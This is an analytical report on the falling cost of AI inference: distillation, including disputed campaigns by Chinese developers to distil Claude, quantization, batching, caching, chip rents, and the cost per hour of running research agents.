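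The student model learns much more from the reasoning than from the answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the transcript gives thousands of tokens showing how to solve it. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic calling transcripts of its model's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillation.

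The student doesn't need many examples. To distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. At the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5, they would cost $100,000. But the student must already be a competent model. DeepSeek used models from the Qwen2.5 family, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained from scratch and released, so the $100,000 covers only the last stage of a much more expensive process.

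### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

Epoch AI collected the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and four of its students on AIME, on GPQA Diamond and on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
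| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much smaller a student can be depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI counts a saving as successful if the model keeps about 95% of the original performance. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter student meets that standard with about a fifth of the teacher's active parameters. On AIME and GPQA Diamond, not even the largest student meets it. MATH is the easiest of the three for these models, and near-maximum scores on it probably understate the differences between them.

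The smallest student scores about the same on GPQA Diamond as the original GPT-4. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%, and the student's margin above that is about one-fifth of its teacher's.

The largest student also shows that distillation can save memory, while mixture of experts saves arithmetic. It needs about a twentieth of the memory that DeepSeek-R1 does, so a small organization can run it on one or two chips. But it does nearly as much arithmetic per token, because it uses all its parameters for each token and DeepSeek-R1, a mixture of experts, uses only some. The student also does worse on all three tests.

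Epoch AI focused on how much computing power distillation saves in training. Distilled models needed several times less computing power for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, to reach a given GPQA Diamond score, and several orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score. Epoch AI did not trust the larger figure because it depends so much on one benchmark, and looked for evidence across broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training combined distillation with other changes, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56%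 of the time.

Epoch AI infers from this that distillation gives a several-fold saving for a broad range of abilities, but calls the evidence weak. One of its cases measures the saving in training tokens and another in parameters, and only a saving in parameters makes the model cheaper to run. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. If that is right, distillation can explain much of a fivefold or tenfold fall in price, but it can't produce such falls every year from the same teacher. Further savings have to come from better teachers, better data or cheaper computing.

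### Where small students fall short

Knowledge is the most obvious loss in a smaller model, because a model stores facts in its parameters and a small one has less room for them. That probably explains why scores on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of science knowledge, fall so much faster than scores on MATH as the students shrink. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models also do worse on questions that depend on recall. An agent can look facts up, but it has to know enough to realize what to look for.

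Reliability over long tasks matters more for research agents, and the exams in the table do not test it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 13% of the time. A student that scores almost as well as its teacher on single questions could therefore be a much worse researcher. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but we can't tell from the scores above how much smaller.

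Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of distilled models, because developers can choose training tasks that resemble the tests. The comparison between GPT-5 and its mini version avoids that problem because ordinary users judge the replies. But a user comparing two chat replies may not notice a weakness that would ruin a week of experiments.

The last limit is that a student model can't learn everything by imitation. The teacher's transcripts cover only situations the teacher reached. A student makes different mistakes, which can leave it in situations it has had no practice getting out of. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because the model learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, for the view that strong reasoning across many settings typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, a developer who distils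 would still need the computing power for it, as well as environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic checks.

But a strong teacher can help with that stage too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as the checker for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. OpenAI similarly said in a February 2026 letter to a US House of Representatives committee that Chinese developers had moved on from extracting reasoning to pipelines that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

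### Access to the teacher

A developer can apply mixture of experts and shorter reasoning to its own model. Distillation also needs a better model to learn from, called the teacher, which somebody has to train first. A developer that owns the teacher, as OpenAI does, can distil it freely, and anyone can distil an open-weight teacher. The owner of a closed teacher can refuse access or limit what customers see.

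Some distillation from closed models was done more or less openly. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, recalls prominent early research on reasoning that built on Google's Gemini. But developers of closed models generally forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models, and during 2026 they began to enforce this much more actively.

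On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all Chinese developers, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The three campaigns differed greatly in size:

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
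| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Agents' coding and tool use are also the abilities an automated researcher would need most, so the campaigns are relevant to how research ability might spread.

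The amount of training data in these exchanges depends on their length. Using Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, and agreed with Lambert that this could meaningfully improve a model. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to train its own student models from R1. The February accusation therefore supports a much stronger claim about MiniMax than about DeepSeek.

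Anthropic used its own records, such as network addresses and request metadata, to identify who ran the campaigns, and other companies confirmed some of its attributions. Its evidence may well be good, but Anthropic isn't neutral. It competes with the accused companies and has long favoured export controls on chips, and it argued that the campaigns justified those controls.

### Denials, countermeasures and delays

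Moonshot issued a denial in July, according to The Business Times. China's government rejected the American claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the claims to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics elsewhere have pointed out that the American companies trained their own models on other people's work without permission. American developers also use Chinese models to train their own. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so this involved no fraudulent accounts.

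In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 151 million unauthorized exchanges with Claude between May and July, more than nine times the February total for all three companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). It attributed over 12 million more to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

Two days before that report, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's original three, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

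The advisory deserves some caution. It says DeepSeek used distillation for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek copied. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. The advisory also claims that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, which goes further than Epoch AI does. In Epoch AI's view, distillation narrows the gap in computing power several-fold but leaves followers with a lot of expensive training to do themselves.

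The agencies recommended that American companies detect suspicious use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Anthropic had already announced a restriction that covered more than distillation. In June 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted its announcement that it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective for people using it to develop competing models, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Under such a restriction, an organization that buys access to a closed model for automated AI research might get worse help than the listed price suggests.

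On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presented early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The methods focus on protecting Claude's written reasoning. The Tribune lists limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic named Z.ai as a company that had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model, and that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

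Even a 90% cut may leave enough tokens to be useful. It would reduce MiniMax's estimated 100 billion tokens to 10 billion, more than twice what DeepSeek needed to train its distilled models. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion, which is probably too few to transfer a broad range of abilities. The figures are also Anthropic's own estimates and cover only the activity it identified. Tom's Hardware reports that distillers have been buying logs of other people's conversations with the models, which the developer can't easily prevent.

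Release schedules may be the best evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on American teacher models. In November The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, partly because of safeguards against distillation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot had switched to other American teacher models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If no developer is safe until all of them block distillers, one lenient company could keep distillation possible.

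It will be hard to separate the effect of these safeguards from that of restrictions on chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Z.ai's schedule could slip further for the same reason.

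Closed developers can still distill their own models and sell the smaller versions cheaply, so the price of a fixed score can keep falling for anyone content to buy access. Organizations that want to run a research-capable model on their own chips are more exposed. They depend on companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai to release one, and those companies are losing access to the models they distill from.

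## Quantization, serving, chips and profit margins

A smaller model needs less arithmetic, but the price of its tokens also depends on what the operator pays for chips, how many tokens each chip produces and how much profit the seller adds. In 2026, token prices fell by about half even though chip rents rose.

### What a token costs to produce

Operators pay for chips by the hour. The rent covers the chip and its memory, the server and network around it, electricity, cooling and the building. An operator that owns its chips bears the same costs in another form. The cost of output is then:

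cost per million tokens = rent per chip-hour × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second per chip × share of time in use)

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that operators still rent in large numbers, rented in mid-October 2026 for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 in advertised rates, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In 2025, DeepSeek published a day of operating figures from the service that ran its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. Each eight-chip server generated about 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip, which is 6.66 million tokens per chip an hour. At that speed, a million tokens cost about $0.41 at the transaction rent and $0.53 at the advertised rent. If the chips stand idle half the time, the $0.41 becomes $0.82.

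Figures like DeepSeek's are rare because companies generally do not publish how efficiently they run their models, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues note in an earlier write-up of their price study. The mechanism behind most of the methods below is clear, but measurements are therefore scattered.

Reading from memory usually limits a chip's speed more than arithmetic does. To write one token, the chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory. DeepSeek-R1 has about 37 billion active parameters, or 37 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes 11 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. A chip that served one user at a time would write about 90 tokens a second, at about $8.40 per million tokens. The model is too big for one chip, but splitting the reading among several leaves the cost per token about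 the same. DeepSeek's real throughput per chip was twenty times higher.

### Quantization

Developers usually train models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which saves memory in direct proportion. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server of eight has 640:

| Bits per parameter | Memory for DeepSeek-R1 | Servers needed | Rent per hour at $2.74 a chip |
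|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,342 GB | 3 | $65.76 |
| 8 | 671 GB | 2 | $43.84 |
| 4 | 336 GB | 1 | $21.92 |

Quantizing to 4 bits also speeds up text generation. The 37 billion active parameters then take up 18.5 gigabytes, and the chip reads them from memory in 5.5 milliseconds, compared with 11 at 8 bits.

Storing parameters in fewer bits loses some accuracy because they have to be rounded. A common method divides the parameters into small groups, finds the largest absolute value in each, and rounds the rest to evenly spaced levels within that range. Eight bits allow 256 levels and four bits allow 16. If a group runs from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart at 8 bits and 0.13 apart at 4 bits, so the worst rounding error grows about seventeenfold. Many of these errors cancel, since each output adds up thousands of products. One unusually large parameter can still hurt accuracy, because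 it widens the range so much that the rest of its group rounds to only a few levels.

Rounding to 8 bits usually causes little loss in quality. The loss at 4 bits depends more on the method, and developers now often train the model with the rounding applied so that it learns to compensate. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025. It stores most of its 117 billion parameters in about 4 bits, so it fits on one H100 instead of the three it would have needed at 16 bits. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in 4 bits later that year and reported that this roughly doubled its speed. Both companies published benchmark scores for the 4-bit versions, so the scores already reflect any loss from rounding.

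Buyers of hosted tokens can't always tell what numerical precision a provider uses. Two companies may sell the same open-weight model at different precision, and the cheaper version may be slightly worse. Studies that combine the lowest price from any provider with a benchmark score from a separate test could therefore slightly overstate how much prices have fallen at a fixed level of capability. Even a small loss of quality matters for research agents, since errors compound over a long job.

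### Serving many users at once

A chip that has fetched the parameters can use them for many requests before it fetches them again. This is batching, and it produces most of the gap between $8.40 and $0.41. Suppose the fetch takes 11 milliseconds for the whole batch and each user adds half a millisecond of separate work:

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second, whole chip | Tokens per second, each user | Cost per million tokens |
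|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 87 | $8.75 |
| 10 | 625 | 62 | $1.22 |
| 100 | 1,640 | 16 | $0.46 |

The half millisecond is assumed, but any such figure gives the same pattern. Larger batches cut the cost steeply at first and then hardly at all, and they make every user wait longer. DeepSeek's users got 20 to 22 tokens a second, which is near the slow end of the range. People dislike waiting, but a research agent running overnight may not need speed, so its operator can choose large batches to lower the cost.

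Older serving software waited for every answer in a batch to finish before it started new ones. If the longest answer ran to 2,000 tokens and the average to 500, three quarters of the capacity went unused. Continuous batching starts a new request as soon as any answer in the batch finishes.

Batching works best with steady traffic from many users, especially for a mixture-of-experts model, where different users' tokens go to different experts. A small batch may send only one or two tokens to each expert, so the chip fetches many parameters to do little computation. Gundlach and colleagues also point to the overhead of routing, load balancing and communication between chips. In their data, mixture-of-experts models dominated the middle and upper part of the open-weight price range, while ordinary models remained cheaper at the bottom.

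### Storing earlier computation

When a model reads a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to process later tokens. The key-value cache keeps these in memory. Without it, a model that read a 1,000-token prompt and wrote a 1,000-token answer would process about 1.5 million tokens, because it would have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token. With the cache it processes 2,000. Nearly all serving software has used this cache for years, so it can't lower prices again.

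The more recent saving comes from keeping the cache after a request ends and reusing it for later requests that begin with the same text. Agents benefit most because they re-read so much. The 2.45 million tokens that an agent re-reads over fifty rounds cost $12.25 at Claude Opus 5's ordinary input price and about $1.23 at the cached price. On the day DeepSeek reported, 56% of its 608 billion input tokens were read from the stored cache.

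Gundlach and colleagues left cached tokens out of their GPQA Diamond costs because the tokens were too few and too cheap to matter. Cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost of SWE-bench Verified, but without historical prices for them, Gundlach and colleagues applied current prices throughout. Their estimate for software repair therefore leaves out any saving from cheaper caching, which may be one of the larger savings for agents.

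### Guessing ahead, and splitting reading from writing

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking five tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the chip fetches the large model's parameters only once. The large model keeps the drafts up to the first it rejects and then adds a token of its own. If it accepts each draft with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

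(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass produces 3.4 tokens on average, compared with 1.9 at 50%. The acceptance rule keeps the large model's own probabilities, so the text is no worse. DeepSeek-V3 uses a small extra module to draft one token ahead. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the model accepted 80 to 90% of these drafts and wrote about 1.8 times as fast, which matches the formula for k = 1. The gain shrinks when a chip is already busy with a large batch, because rejected drafts use arithmetic that could have served other users' requests.

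Reading a prompt and writing an answer also place different demands on a chip. A model reads all the tokens of a prompt together, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, but it writes one token at a time and spends most of that time fetching data from memory. If the same chips do both, a long prompt delays answers already in progress. Large operators therefore use separate groups of chips for the two stages and send the key-value cache from one to the other. DeepSeek did this, and each server read about 73,700 tokens a second, including cached ones, or wrote about 14,800. It did not report how much the separation alone saved. The method suits large services because it requires fast links between the groups and enough traffic to keep both busy.

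### New chips

Epoch AI estimates that the peak computing power buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. It calculated this by dividing the combined peak computing power of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Computing power per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, while most of the money went to H100s, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers shifted to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. By the end of 2025, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, provided 2.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100.

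Google's and Amazon's own chips look better still, at 5.9 and 4.4 times the H100. But Epoch AI priced those at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. Much of the difference is Nvidia's profit. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin in the quarter to October as 74.8%, so its customers pay about four times what the products cost Nvidia. Companies that design their own chips avoid most of that markup. Universities and smaller companies benefit only if Google or Amazon passes on the saving when renting out its chips.

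Epoch AI's measure uses the peak arithmetic speed on a chip's specification sheet, but the speed of generating tokens depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory. The measure also uses purchase prices. An organization that rents chips benefits from a better one only if rents fall accordingly, and in 2026 they didn't.

### Splitting the fall into causes

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate what each of these changes contributed to the falling price of a fixed score. Their method compares all models with open-weight models alone. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should push its price down to roughly the cost of the chips. If prices fall faster across all models than among open-weight ones, the difference should come from closed developers cutting their margins. They then divide the open-weight rate by the yearly improvement in hardware and call the remainder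 algorithmic progress:

annual price factor = margins × hardware × algorithms

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight only | Margins | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 1.43 | 3.2 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.43 | 3.3 |

"Algorithms" covers everything else that lets a chip do more, including quantization, serving software, mixture of experts, better training data and distillation. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and just under half on AIME, where profit margins account for more than a third.

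The agreement between 3.2 and 3.3 is less certain than it looks. The 90% interval for the open-weight rate is 2.2 to 9.6 on GPQA Diamond and 1.9 to 11.3 on AIME. Both overlap the corresponding intervals for all models combined, so the data can't firmly establish that margins shrank at all. The result also holds only for models on the Pareto frontier. With every model included, open-weight prices on GPQA Diamond fell 1.2-fold a year. Dividing that by the hardware improvement leaves a factor of 0.85 for algorithms, which would mean that models became less efficient. That is hard to believe, and the low factor more likely comes from including models that developers built for other purposes.

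The hardware figure matters less. Gundlach and colleagues took 1.43 from an Epoch AI page, reading it as a 30% yearly fall in cost (1 / 0.7 = 1.43). But the page's title, as they cite it, refers to performance per dollar improving around 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Epoch AI based that estimate on the price of whole servers, adjusted for inflation. The newer figure in its *Trends in AI* (2026) is 1.49. Using 1.3 gives a factor for algorithms of about 3.6, and using 1.49 gives about 3.1. The timing could matter more, since chips improved much faster than average in 2025, during most of the period the price data cover.

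The earlier write-up instead used mid-2025 prices for every model, old and new. All providers were using similar hardware, so the comparison excluded hardware progress. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, the price of the cheapest open-weight model in each score band fell by a factor of 7 to 28 a year, or about 12 on average. A regression on all open-weight models in a middle range of scores gave a factor of 3 to 4. The same team's estimates of algorithmic progress thus range from a factor of about 3 to 12 a year, and the lower end has more support. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, which favours agents because they read far more than they write.

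Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, attributes −0.9% of the fall in cost to chips and 103.7% to a residual, which Du interprets as better software and model design. But the residual contains anything the other terms miss, possibly including thinner profit margins. Du's own evidence suggests that margins did shrink, since the paper dates a break in prices to May 2024 and describes the later fall as driven by competition. Its clearest case is DeepSeek-R1, which went on sale at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI was charging $15 for its reasoning model o1.

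### Open-weight prices as a stand-in for cost

It is reasonable to expect competition among hosts to push prices toward cost, but it does not guarantee that the two are equal. DeepSeek's servers cost $87,072 for one day, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Charging R1's list prices for every token would have brought in $562,027, more than six times as much. DeepSeek's actual income was well below that because it gave some access away, charged less for V3 and offered discounts at night. The $87,072 also leaves out staff, research and training. Still, R1's list price was several times the cost of running the chips, even though anyone could host the model and compete with DeepSeek. Other hosts probably served R1 less efficiently, which would make the lowest open-weight price closer to an average operator's cost than to the best operator's.

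Prices also depend on speed. A provider that runs small batches to answer customers quickly has higher costs than one that uses its chips fully. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and use the lowest price from any provider to reduce the problem. Hosts may also price below cost temporarily to win customers. Some prices rise when cheap hosts stop offering an older model. The study left out those increases, which makes sense for measuring technical progress, but an organization that depends on one particular model would have to pay them.

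The price of the same open-weight model can also rise for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Under30CEO's *LLM API Pricing Climbs as Alibaba Lifts DeepSeek Rates* (2026) reports that Alibaba raised its output price for one hosted DeepSeek model from $0.40 to $1.32 per million tokens in October. The report relies on a single price tracker, and Alibaba gave no explanation.

### Savings that can recur

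Past rates of price decline are a poor guide to the future when they include one-time savings. Gundlach and colleagues note that closed developers can cut their margins only until they reach the competitive price. Based on their figures, if margins stopped shrinking, prices would fall by a factor of about 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond instead of 5.3, or about 100-fold instead of 150-fold over three years. On AIME, the three-year decline would be about 100-fold instead of 1,600-fold.

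Several technical savings also have limits. Chip utilization can't exceed 100%, and an operator that already runs large batches gains little from larger ones. Quantization from 16 to 4 bits cuts memory by a factor of four. Going from 4 to 2 bits would halve it again, but rounding does much more harm with only four levels for each parameter. Caching can at most make re-reading nearly free, and then most of the cost comes from the tokens the agent writes.

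Gains from better chips and better-trained small models are more repeatable. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and does 200 times the work, so work per dollar rose 37-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year over nine years. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues saw room for high-scoring models to make more use of quantization, distillation and mixture of experts. They also mention models that write several tokens at once, which would directly relieve the memory bottleneck. No one has shown that such a model can match the best ordinary ones at a lower cost.

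### Dearer chips and cheaper tokens in 2026

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. Rents rose partly because of demand from agents and partly because of memory, whose contract prices in early 2026 were heading for four to five times their level a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations, which tightened supply further. Data-centre space and gas turbines also became more expensive. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and arranges deals between buyers and sellers, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage.

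Other evidence supports it, though. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents since January had risen 35% for the H100, 160% for the newer H200 and 120% for the B200, a Blackwell chip. A customer renting a B200 at 2.2 times the January rate needs 2.2 times as many tokens per hour from it to keep the cost per token the same. Gopal and Jayaprakash reported in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand rates for some Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from 1 October and its memory prices by about 41%, its second increase in three months.

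The supply of AI chips and data centres responds slowly to demand. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory. Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. By November, opposition to new data centres had become an election issue in the United States.

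Token prices, by contrast, fell. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) describes two indexes. One, from the data company Silicon Data, fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to under $1 in October. The other tracks spending with OpenAI and Anthropic by American businesses that use the payments company Ramp, and it fell 48% from its February peak. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that token prices had dropped nearly 60% since May.

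These indexes do not hold quality constant. The Silicon Data index falls when customers switch to cheaper models, and both probably fall when agents use more cached input. But OpenAI and Anthropic also cut prices. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the drop to a price war between them and to cheaper open models, and concludes that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed their income. Rising chip rents and falling token prices aren't enough to show this, because a chip can now produce more tokens per hour. A seller whose rent rises by 60% and whose token price falls by 60% needs four times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. Better software, smaller models and cached input could provide much of that increase. If they fell short, the difference came out of profits, and that can't continue indefinitely.

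Rents showed some signs of easing in late November. SpaceX reportedly cut its rates for smaller groups of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35%, to between $10 and $12 an hour, after Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* cites SemiAnalysis for this, and none of the companies had commented. In the same week, the implied rental price of the B300, the chip used in the GB300, fell 5.7% to $10.85, while the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

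### What a small operator can copy

A small operator can combine many of the technical savings. It can download an open-weight model quantized to 4 bits and run it on free serving software that includes continuous batching, key-value caching and speculative decoding. That software reduces the advantage of the largest companies, though they can still tune it to their own models and chips.

A small operator has trouble keeping the chips busy. Running a 4-bit DeepSeek-R1 on one server of eight H100s costs $21.92 an hour, or about $192,000 a year, regardless of use. Ten agents that each write 20 tokens a second produce 0.72 million tokens an hour. That works out to about $30 per million tokens, more than Anthropic charges for output from Claude Opus 5. About 700 agents would have to write at once to match DeepSeek's throughput and bring the cost down to $0.41 per million tokens. Using separate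 chips for reading prompts and writing output requires still more traffic.

Small buyers also get worse terms for chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. AI developers were reserving tens of thousands of chips for four or five years and renewing their old leases, so little capacity came back onto the market. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that customers of the Indian cloud company Neysa faced price increases of 50 to 70% when they renewed one-year contracts for H100s, and that new customers were signing for at least three years to protect themselves. Some investors refuse to fund such commitments because models change so quickly.

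A small organization can avoid this by buying tokens for an open-weight model from a company that hosts it for many customers and so keeps its batches full. Some of the Indian companies cut their costs sharply by moving from leading closed models to hosted open ones. The organization can then get nearly all of the savings in serving without renting a chip, but it pays the host's margin, and its prompts and results pass through someone else's servers.

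## What a fleet of research agents costs to run

An organization that buys tokens from a host knows the price of each token but not how many its agents will use. The useful unit is the agent-hour, which is one research agent running for one hour. The cost of an agent-hour depends on how often the agent calls the model, how much text the model re-reads at each call and how much it writes.

### Tokens in an agent-hour

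An agent re-reads the record of its job at every step, so it uses far more tokens than a person chatting with a model, and most of them are cached input. By August 2026, agents on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, were using about five times as many tokens as people, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. In September, re-reading old conversation made up 96% of all input to one consultancy's coding agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test of serving hardware that uses coding agents with records of up to a million tokens, and over 95% of the input in that test also comes from the cache.

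The price of an agent-hour is then:

cost per agent-hour = calls per hour × (record length × cached price + new input × input price + output × output price)

Epoch AI has published a plausible record length of 262,000 tokens. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* models how many agent requests the world's AI chips could serve at once. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the model's standard request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones for the chip to process.

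Anthropic's operations give a rough figure for how many model calls an agent makes per hour. The company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month. August has 744 hours, so 30,000 agents run for 22.3 million agent-hours, and a billion decisions is about 45 an hour for each agent, or one every 80 seconds. This assumes that the monitor covered only those agents and that each decision takes one model call. If the monitor also covered agents on other platforms, the true rate is lower.

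At 45 calls an hour and a record of 262,000 tokens, an agent re-reads 11.8 million tokens an hour. Claude Opus 5 charges $0.50 per million for cached input, so the re-reading costs $5.90. If the 1,000 new tokens in each call are all output, at $25 per million, they add $1.13. The total is about $7, and it depends mostly on the length of the record:

| Average record | Re-reading | Writing | Cost per agent-hour |
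|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 tokens | $2.95 | $1.13 | $4.07 |
| 262,000 tokens | $5.90 | $1.13 | $7.02 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | $22.50 | $1.13 | $23.63 |

Without the cache, the hour in the middle row would cost about $60. Research agents may lose the cache more often than coding agents do, because they can wait a long time for experiments, while providers store cached text for a limited time and charge more to store it for longer. Bai and colleagues priced their runs at the rate for five minutes of storage. If the cache expires while an agent waits an hour for an experiment, it costs at least $1.31 for the model to read 262,000 tokens afresh, as much as re-reading cached text costs over ten ordinary calls.

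Agents that never wait cost a lot more. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes an agent that writes 100 tokens a second while it works, and treats re-reading as nearly free for the operator. At that speed the agent writes 360,000 tokens an hour, which would cost $9 at Claude Opus 5's output price. A customer also pays for the re-reading. If the agent writes 1,000 tokens per call, it makes 360 calls an hour, and re-reading a 262,000-token record each time adds $47 an hour.

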